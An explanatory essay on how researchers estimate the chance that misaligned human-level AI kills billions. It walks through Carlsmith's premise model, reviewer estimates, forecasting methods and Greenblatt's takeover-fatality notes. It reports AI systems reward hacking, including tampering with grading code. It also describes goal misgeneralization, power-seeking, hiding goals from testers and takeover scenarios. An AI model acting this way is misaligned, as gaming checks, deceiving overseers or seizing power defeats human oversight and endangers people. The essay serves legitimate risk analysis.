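# How likely is it that badly specified human-level AI would kill billions of people?

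## What exactly is being estimated

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Many people who study or build AI expect it within decades, and some expect it within a few years. A number of them fear that such a system with the wrong goals could kill more people than any war or plague in history. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have tried to estimate how likely this is, and their estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty.

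Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can refer to different events. One sceptical writer puts the chance of a catastrophe in which about a billion people die at one in a thousand. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on giving AI the goals its makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills every human being within the next decade above one in ten, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

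Comparing these two on the same event does not bring them any closer. Extinction would kill more than a billion people, so anyone who gives it more than a 10% chance must give a billion deaths at least as high a chance. The two therefore differ by a factor of at least 100 on a billion deaths and about 50,000 on extinction, which the sceptic puts at one in 500,000. Other disputes do shrink once both sides name the same event. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about advanced AI, and that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different views on risk.

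### Human-level AI and wrong goals

Definitions of human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), vary a good deal in how much they require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues require AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter standard, "high-level machine intelligence". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the definition from a 2016 survey: unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some forecasters use a stricter standard still and compare the machine with the best human professional in each field.

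The choice of definition matters because it changes the forecast date, and any estimate with a deadline depends on that date. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two descriptions that sound alike.

An AI is badly specified if it can satisfy the objective its makers wrote down without achieving what they intended. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), from the AI company OpenAI, describes a program trained to play a boat-racing game by reinforcement learning, a method in which the program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The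 boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. Newer systems also pursue the written objective at the expense of the intended one, even when they can describe what the user wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers tampered with the code that graded their work.

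A poorly specified AI is one whose training or instructions give it a goal other than the one its makers intended. An AI can also learn the wrong goal when its makers specify the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues call this failure "goal misgeneralization" in their 2022 paper of that name, and stress that the system pursues the undesired goal competently.

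A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat's behaviour, while the coin agent needed more varied training. This difference matters less when estimating deaths, because either fault alone is enough to leave a capable system working towards something nobody wanted. Most published estimates are about misaligned AI, a broader term that covers both faults, so they should be at least as high as estimates restricted to badly written goals.

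### Four choices behind every estimate

A clear estimate has to specify the outcome, the cause, the time span and the assumptions about what has already happened. Many estimates leave at least one of these unspecified.

The outcome is the hardest of these to define. A mass-death catastrophe kills at least about a billion people. Forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete to make accurate predictions, use a similar threshold, the death of 10% of humanity within five years, which is a little over 800 million people. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some tournaments also count a fall in population to below 5,000. A mass-death catastrophe could fall far short of extinction. Michael Vermeer of RAND pointed out in Scientific American in 2025 that a pathogen lethal to 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors might be enough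 for the species to recover.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It need not involve mass death, and neither does an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people control what happens in the world. The probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of a billion deaths, but the probability of existential catastrophe can be higher or lower than that. A plague that killed two billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, whereas an irreversible takeover that ruined humanity's future would be one even if nobody died. Sources also differ in how they use "10% of humanity". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it *affects* about a tenth of the world's population, and their examples include mass unemployment.

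The informal term P(doom), for someone's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI, makes none of these distinctions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that doesn't specify how many people would die. Grey and Segerie warn that experts mean different things by "doom", but their own list obscures some of these differences. It lists Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, at 46%, which was Christiano's probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano gave a 20% probability that most people would die in the same period.

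Christiano's 20% also shows how an estimate depends on which causes of death it counts. Eleven points were for deaths through an AI takeover, and the other nine were for deaths without one, such as those from war or terrorism made more destructive by new technology. Only some of these deaths bear on the danger of badly specified AI. If a terrorist uses an obedient AI to design a virus, the terrorist has caused a disaster with AI, but the AI did what its user intended. An estimate of deaths from AI in general will therefore be higher than an estimate of deaths from AI with the wrong goals, and the two dangers call for different precautions.

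Grey and Segerie note that many experts give no time span for their estimates. Without one, the same figure can describe risks that differ several-fold. A 10% risk per decade, if it held steady, would add up to about 65% over a century, while a 10% risk per century, spread evenly, is about 1% per decade. AI risk is unlikely to be steady, since most of it presumably falls around the time when very capable systems first appear. That is one reason some forecasters, including Christiano, measure risk from the arrival of such systems rather than from a calendar date.

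The estimate also depends on what it takes for granted. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened, and statements about AI are often conditional even when they don't appear to be. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Someone who thinks nobody will build superintelligence this century could agree with him and still put the risk for the century near zero. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argues that AI could threaten human existence without reaching human level, a danger that an estimate leaves out if it assumes human-level AI.

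### What a stated probability means

These numbers are subjective probabilities, not measured frequencies. Each expresses how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who says "one in a thousand" thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the single black ball from an urn of a thousand. When comparable events have happened many times, a forecaster can start from the base rate, which is how often the event occurred among similar past cases (the reference class). Nobody has yet built human-level AI and counted the results, so people disagree about which reference class to use. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives 10–20% for human extinction, but he also told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is making "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

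Guesses can still be better or worse. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which a weather forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of this kind of accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within months or a few years. Very small probabilities are much harder to check. If a thousand independent events each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the chance that none happens is better than one in three. Even a thousand resolved forecasts would therefore be little help in telling whether the forecaster should have said one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. AI forecasting has nowhere near that many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the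 lack of them for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

The choice of average can change a survey's headline figure. The median is the middle answer. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few very high ones can pull it far upwards. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean about 23%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 655 researchers gave a probability that AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. Their median was 5% and their mean 14.4%. Both are correct summaries, and both cover disempowerment as well as extinction, although Grey and Segerie report the mean as "extinction risk".

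### The estimate as a product

A forecaster can make the assumptions explicit by writing the probability as a chain. For billions of people to die because of badly specified human-level AI, four things have to happen: people build the AI, they specify it badly, it gains the power to do great harm, and billions die as a result. With a vertical bar for "given that", the chance of the whole chain is

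P(built) × P(badly specified | built) × P(great power | built and badly specified) × P(billions die | all of the above).

Each factor after the first is conditional on everything before it. The third, for instance, is the chance that an AI with the wrong goals becomes powerful despite efforts by its makers and everyone else to stop it. That chance depends on more than the AI's ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three conditions for a loss of human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. An AI with the wrong goals may have little chance to act on them if nobody connects it to anything important.

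Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to human-level AI being built and 0.2 to its being badly specified. The product is 0.18. If the forecaster's total is one in a thousand, the last two factors must multiply to 0.001 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56%. This is the forecaster's probability that badly specified human-level AI would kill billions if it existed. It is about one in 180, more than five times the total. A second forecaster who accepts the same first two factors but arrives at a total of one in ten must give the last two about 56%. The two forecasters disagree only about what would happen once badly specified human-level AI existed.

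People can arrive at the 0.56% in different ways. One person may think that such an AI has an even chance of gaining great power but would then kill billions in only about one case in ninety, perhaps because it would have no reason to. Another may reverse the two numbers, giving the AI about a one-in-ninety chance of gaining that power and an even chance of killing billions if it does. A third may put each step at about 7.5%. All three report the same total of one in a thousand. New evidence that AI systems can escape human control should raise the second person's estimate a great deal and the first person's hardly at all, since the first already grants an even chance of the AI gaining power and the total can at most double.

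If the forecaster raises the probability of bad specification from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the later factors alone, the total rises from one in a thousand to one in 250. To keep the total at one in a thousand, the forecaster would have to believe that badly specified AI is only a quarter as dangerous as they previously thought. If a shorter deadline reduces the chance of building human-level AI within the period from 0.9 to 0.3, the total falls from one in a thousand to one in three thousand, even though the forecaster's opinion of how dangerous the AI would be hasn't changed.

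The chain covers a single route to disaster, and deaths from misuse, war or AI below human level would have to be added separately. The choice of four links is arbitrary. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six in one of the best-known estimates of this kind.

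## Estimates built by multiplying the steps of an argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely it is that people will build capable AI systems with the wrong goals before 2070, that these systems will seek power to pursue those goals, and that humanity will permanently lose control of its future to them. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

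The systems Carlsmith had in mind must beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They must also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to foresee how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He deliberately set this bar lower than human-level AI and accepted that some systems that clear it might not be very threatening.

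The argument depends on the claim that an AI system can reach almost any goal more easily with more money, more computing power and nobody able to shut it down. A system that plans well towards a goal its makers did not intend would therefore have a reason to seek this kind of power and to resist anyone who would take it away. Carlsmith illustrates this with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The programs earned rewards only for hiding or seeking successfully, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place because controlling them helped a team win.

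### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 21% |
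| Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He based the 65% for feasibility on his own view of AI progress and on colleagues' forecasts, one of which put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. He put incentives at 80% because much of what people want from AI, such as running a company or a series of experiments, seems to require planning and a broad understanding of the world. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do this work without forming a system that plans as a whole.

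Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty comes from comparing two kinds of system. He thought it would be very hard to build one that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves in the circumstances it will meet, which is all its makers need. Training that penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot, and testing should expose many bad systems before release. But a system might hide its goals until it is released, or a company might see the danger and release it anyway for fear of falling behind.

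If dangerous systems are that tempting, he reasoned, somebody careless will probably use them, so he put the chance of large-scale damage at 65%. Large-scale here means a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The main reason for doubt is that smaller accidents would come first and people might act on them. He gave a 40% chance to the next step, from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. Governments could still respond with recalls, bans and treaties, though a world that had let things go so far would already be handling the problem badly. He gave the final step 95%, but admitted that he had not thought much about it.

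The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit the premises. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind, and he got about 40% when he used high-end values for every premise. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new values for the premises. Complete certainty about feasibility would raise the product only to 8%, so he had probably also changed his mind about a later premise or given more weight to disasters outside the six premises.

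### The part that concerns badly specified AI

The estimate is as low as 5% largely because it includes doubt about whether anyone will build these systems by 2070 and whether aligning them will be hard. Someone asking how dangerous misaligned AI would be is already assuming both. If we grant the first three premises, the other three multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. Even this includes some doubt about whether anyone would release a misaligned system, since the third premise is only that safe systems are much harder to build.

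Carlsmith's 25% is a probability of existential catastrophe, which he defined by the loss of humanity's prospects rather than by deaths. His list of ways AI could disempower people includes biological weapons and attacks on food and water, but he also noted that a system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services. To turn his figure into a probability of mass death, a forecaster must multiply it by the chance that billions die if AI takes over, and opinions on that chance differ widely. A chance of one in two would give 12.5%, and one in ten would give 2.5%.

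A forecaster would also have to add the probability that misaligned AI kills a billion people, with an engineered disease for example, but fails to take control. In Carlsmith's chain, that outcome would count as humanity avoiding the catastrophe.

### How reviewers filled in the same steps

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to estimate the probability of each premise, and twelve reviews are public. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002%, or one in five million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77% from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) estimated about 0.5% in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to assess the same premises, and their combined overall estimate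 was 1%.

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a value for all six steps. The middle columns of the table below show the product of the first three values and the product of the last three, and the final column shows the total each reviewer reported.

| Reviewer | Dangerous systems feasible, wanted and hard to align | Existential catastrophe, if so | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.015% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
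| Ben Garfinkel | 3.6% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 8% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, combined | 42% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 36% | 6.3% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 22% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 21% | 25% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 23% | 40% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 32% | 36% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 52% | 84% | 65% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every step up to the existence of dangerous systems. They gave those steps a combined probability of 42%, twice his figure. Their overall estimate was lower because they thought people would almost certainly cope, with only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Their 0.5% for the later steps is close to the 0.56% that a forecaster in the previous section needed to reach a total of one in a thousand,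 although the 0.56% was for deaths rather than disempowerment.

Some overall estimates differ from the product of their steps. The superforecasters' six combined values multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, because a group's typical answers to six questions need not multiply to its typical overall estimate. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He suspected that multiplying steps in this way pushes estimates down.

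Most of the reviewers could accept that dangerous systems are fairly likely and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about what would happen next. Aschenbrenner's review gives one of the fullest arguments for optimism on that point. He expected a misaligned system to emerge in a world already full of other advanced AI, which people could use to defend computer networks, counter propaganda and fight back. AI also depends on data centres and chip shipments, and a navy can bomb the data centres and stop the shipments. He compared such a system to China, which he described as a very misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. He argued that competition keeps agents like that in check and would do the same for AI.

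In his written answers Carlsmith accepted that the AI systems might compete with one another, but he didn't think this would protect people. Humans compete with one another constantly, and no single human has conquered the chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. People would stay in control only if they, or AI systems loyal to them, could keep up with the misaligned ones. People also couldn't count on the systems failing one at a time, because if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

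Aschenbrenner wrote that he would expect people to lose if one system suddenly leapt far ahead of the rest, or if many systems hid their intentions for years and then turned on people together. Whether either would happen is partly a technical question, and he wrote that research on it could substantially change his estimate. He also gave the final premise a probability of only 50%, because he thought systems that people failed to correct would probably have values only slightly different from human ones.

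### The multiple-stage fallacy

The number of steps an argument is divided into can affect the final estimate as much as anything known about AI. Six steps at about 32% each multiply to one in a thousand. Someone who divides the same argument into three steps has to put each at 10% to get that result, while someone who divides it into twelve can put each at about 56%. None of those twelve estimates would look extreme, and every step would be rated more likely than not, but the conclusion would still come out very unlikely.

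In the online article *multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued that people should not make estimates by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. His example was a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate and gave him a 2% chance. That is close to the 1.6% that six stages at 50% each would give. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's method left at most a 50% chance for each of the last two, or 25% for both, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

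Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so one such event proves little about the forecast. The stronger criticism is that 50% was too low for the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages that were supposed to stop him is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes account of everything that came before it. Forecasters find this hard because they tend to judge each stage from the world they know, instead of imagining one where several things they didn't expect have already happened.

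Carlsmith's step from large-scale damage to disempowerment is open to the same criticism. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, alignment has proved hard, early warnings have failed to stop careless companies, and governments have not coordinated. The same people would then have to stop something worse. Carlsmith agreed that things would look dire by then, but he went no higher than 40% because a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of disempowering all of humanity, and he thought it possible, though far from certain, that the world would start responding effectively before that happened. The superforecasters' 5% is harder to reconcile with these failures, unless they had strong reasons to think that people who couldn't prevent the damage could contain it.

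A chain of premises can also leave out other ways the same outcome could happen. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or a laboratory might build one out of curiosity, with no commercial incentive. Carlsmith listed such cases and called his figure a lower bound on the danger from power-seeking AI. To check whether the number of steps affected the result, he also restated the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that this was weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking about the original six premises.

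In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky called the report's 5% estimate the result of "a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". One researcher replied that a 10% chance of ruin still looked fine in retrospect, since there had been little evidence either way.

Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply to an attack on his own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. He wrote that listing the stages forces a forecaster to think them through and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much can go wrong with a plan. A vivid story can seem likely as a whole even when it needs many things to happen. Some superforecasters distrust long arguments about AI for this reason, and Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. His scenario struck him as "a very specific way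 things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which a long list of possible routes to an event can inflate its probability. Ten independent routes at 1% each give a total of nearly 10%. If the forecaster rates each route a little too high, at 5%, the total is about 40%. A writer can therefore raise an estimate by listing more routes to disaster or lower it by listing more obstacles. Forecasters can guard against both mistakes by dividing the argument in several ways and checking whether the answers agree.

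### Ranges instead of single numbers

Alex Bates, a health economist by background, raised a different problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Carlsmith's method puts one number on each step, although everyone, including Carlsmith, is very unsure what the number should be. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that AGI had been invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude AI that somebody deliberately set on a catastrophic task. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%.

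Bates then had a computer pick a respondent at random for each of the six questions, multiply their answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or more. Low answers affect the product more than high ones, because a single answer of 10% cuts it to a tenth, and even an answer of 100% can't raise it. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

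The 1.6% is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and the geometric mean of 5,000 numbers is the 5,000th root of their product. It is much more sensitive to very small values than the ordinary average. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The geometric mean is 2%, but the probability of disaster is the ordinary average, about 20%, because there is an even chance that we face the 40% risk, so someone placing a bet should use the 20%.

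The same holds for the simulation. When a computer draws the six answers independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from chance variation, and that product is the 18.7% Bates started from. So the simulation doesn't show that disaster is less likely than people thought. It does show that if the risk really is either very small or very large, finding out which would be valuable. Bates drew the same conclusion and urged funders to spend more on finding out.

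The random draws also assume that a person's answers to different questions are independent. The answers from reviewers of Carlsmith's report don't fit that assumption very well. Kokotajlo gave every step at least 75%, whereas Thorstad gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. The steps themselves may also be linked, because if AI goals are hard to control, a system is more likely to do harm and people are more likely to fail to correct it.

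Correlation between a person's answers can greatly change the result. Suppose half the respondents answer 90% to all six questions and the other half answer 10% to all six. Drawing each answer separately gives an average risk of 1.6%, with 89% of the results below 3%. Keeping each person's answers together gives an average of 27%, with only half the results below 3%. The geometric mean is about 0.07% in both cases, so it does not reflect the difference. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated, and did not manage to build a version that accounted for the correlation.

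Answers in the real survey are surely less correlated than in this example. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, they gave 23.2% on average, somewhat more than the 18.7% from multiplying their average answers for each step. Correlated answers could produce this gap, but people's direct guesses might differ from their step-by-step ones for other reasons.

### Four ways to survive

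*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any system that would. The paper compares these to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

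They raise a separate difficulty for each story. Scientific barriers to superintelligence would have to hold even though AI might help to improve AI. Even if they held, millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous. A ban would have to last for thousands of years while every country and company had something to gain by breaking it. Powerful AI might come into conflict with people over scarce resources or over their attempts to control it. Detection would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful.

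In this framework too, the probability of disaster is a product, because disaster requires all four protections to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. For the risk to be as low as one in a thousand, each could have only about an 18% chance of failing. An optimist would have to believe, for example, that if scientific obstacles don't prevent powerful AI and no ban holds, its goals still have an 82% chance of being safe, and that if they are unsafe, people have an 82% chance of catching every dangerous system in time. Cappelen and colleagues think that dismissing the risk requires this kind of unreasonable confidence.

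Their argument requires sceptics to state which protections they are relying on, but it doesn't establish how likely each one is to work. The result also depends on how many protections are counted. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of working, such as rival AI systems keeping one another in check as Aschenbrenner expected, would halve the 6%. The protections may also fail together. For example, the same commercial race that prevents a ban could lead companies to skimp on detection.

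The 6% estimate also covers a broader risk than Carlsmith's. The three philosophers look a few thousand years ahead. They count a loss of human autonomy as failure to survive even if nobody dies, though they don't count a mere loss of political control. They also include the risk that terrorists misuse obedient AI. The probability that badly specified AI kills billions this century could therefore be far lower than 6%.

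### The case for near certainty

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares praised the report but called its 5% estimate "much too low". He replaced its six premises with three: an 85% chance that the systems become feasible by 2070, a 95% chance that aligning them is hard, and a 95% chance that misaligned systems then bring about an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 77%. Soares thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail at alignment even if it were not very difficult. He also expected warnings to be of little use, because he thought few systems would be capable enough to do serious damage but not capable enough to win.

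Soares and Yudkowsky made the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Their claim is about deaths, unlike Carlsmith's conclusion. They want to stop people from building such a system.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well. They don't write its goals directly, and nobody can yet tell what those goals are by examining the trained system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to end up with strange aims that happened to coincide with good behaviour in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception. Carlsmith used the same comparison. The coin-collecting agent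 in the previous section had the same problem on a smaller scale.

They argue that a superintelligence could pursue almost any such aim better with more energy and raw materials, and that people would die because it used up what they need to live, not because it hated them. They claim to know that it would win but not how, just as a beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. They also argue that humanity would not get a second try, because the first real test of an alignment method would be on a system already able to kill everyone. If all this is right, the steps are not separate chances of escape, and there is little point in multiplying moderate probabilities for each.

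In a critical review published that year, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the book conflates two kinds of misalignment. An AI system is imperfectly aligned if it does not always try to do what its makers want, which MacAskill agreed is likely. It is catastrophically misaligned if it would try to disempower humanity given the chance, which he argued does not follow from imperfect alignment. He also thought evolution was a poor guide to AI training. Nobody was steering evolution to give people a particular goal, whereas developers can watch an AI system in many situations, including ones designed to tempt it, and correct what they dislike throughout training. He also objected that the book relies on a sudden leap in ability. If progress is more gradual, people can test their methods on systems only slightly weaker than the next ones.

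MacAskill's objection to the evolutionary parallel is a good reason to doubt near certainty, because much of the book's case that training will miss its target by a wide margin rests on that parallel. His objection about gradual progress is less decisive. A system that could not win if it rebelled has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour may not show what a stronger successor would do once it could win. A critic who doubts near certainty may also still be far above one in a thousand. Someone who accepts Soares's first two numbers but gives misaligned systems a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe gets an estimate of 40%. To reach one in a thousand, that critic would have to lower the 50% to about 0.12%.

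## If AI took control, how many people would die

Carlsmith's chain and Soares's shorter one both leave out the last factor, the chance that AI systems would kill billions of people after taking control. Few people have published a number for it. One of the most detailed attempts is *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guessed that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all living people would die, on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He called the piece "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

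He defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than honest trade with people. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover. He also counts people as dead if the AI changes them into someone very different without their consent. A count of ordinary deaths in the first few years would be somewhat lower.

### Why an AI in control might kill people or spare them

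Greenblatt, like Soares and Yudkowsky, thinks that if an AI had full control and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, most likely because industrial growth would boil the oceans or consume the living world. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares added that an indifferent AI would have a second reason to get rid of people, since anyone who has built one superintelligence might build another to compete with it. He compared people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car and which are still around because some people like them.

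Greenblatt doubts that the AI would be so indifferent. Keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. With that delay, it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Christiano made this point to Soares in 2023 by comparing the AI to people, who willingly spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources (about $100 a year) on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

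Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would have at least this slight motivation at 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at about 20%. It might not be enough if an AI were unwilling to accept even a month's delay, if several competing AIs each feared falling behind if they spared people, or if an AI never got round to sparing people, as human organisations often neglect things they care about only a little. These estimates imply a roughly 70% chance that people would survive industrial growth (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). He raised this to about 75% because some AIs might care about people a good deal and others might not want to expand quickly.

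His estimates for all three causes of death are these:

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| AI has goals that require killing or remaking people | 8% | 4% | not given |
| AI kills to win or keep power | not given | 5% | about 25% |

The figure in the last row applies only if industrial growth has not already killed everyone. If the causes were independent, the extinction figures would combine to about 22%, close to his final estimate of 25%. He expected about 35% of people to die in the remaining 75% of cases, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the average toll to about half of humanity.

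Greenblatt gave no probability that a takeover would kill at least a billion people, but his average of 50% of humanity killed implies a probability of at least 43%. A billion people are about 12% of humanity. The probability is lowest if every takeover that kills a billion people kills everyone, and every other takeover kills just under 12%. In that case, 43% of takeovers would have to kill everyone to bring the average to 50%. If some takeovers killed a third or a half of humanity, the probability of a billion deaths would have to be higher to give the same average.

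These numbers imply that the last factor reduces the risk by little more than half. A forecaster who accepts them and still puts the overall risk at one in a thousand must think that AI is very unlikely to take control.

### How much depends on slight kindness

This calculation depends most on the 85% chance that AIs would care about people at least a little. One reader of the notes accepted the reasoning but put that chance at only 10–15%. Using 12% instead lowers people's chance of surviving industrial growth from about 70% to about 10%.

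Greenblatt considered two reasons an AI might keep people alive. It might care about them itself, or someone else might offer it something in exchange for their survival. That other party could be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or one that it never meets. A deal with a civilisation it never meets would be acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain between parties who can't communicate but can each predict what the other would do. In the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that trade accounted for about 60% of his optimism and the AI's own kindness for 40%. He put the chance that AIs would care enough without any trade at about 35%. If we use only that 35% and keep his 20% chance that a slight motivation to keep people alive fails, the chance that people survive industrial growth is about 28%.

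Anyone who finds bargains with unseen aliens implausible should therefore expect many more deaths than Greenblatt does. Soares wrote that one version of the idea had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. He did find it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but he would count that as death. Greenblatt would not, provided that the people were content with it on reflection, so the two disagree partly about what counts as death.

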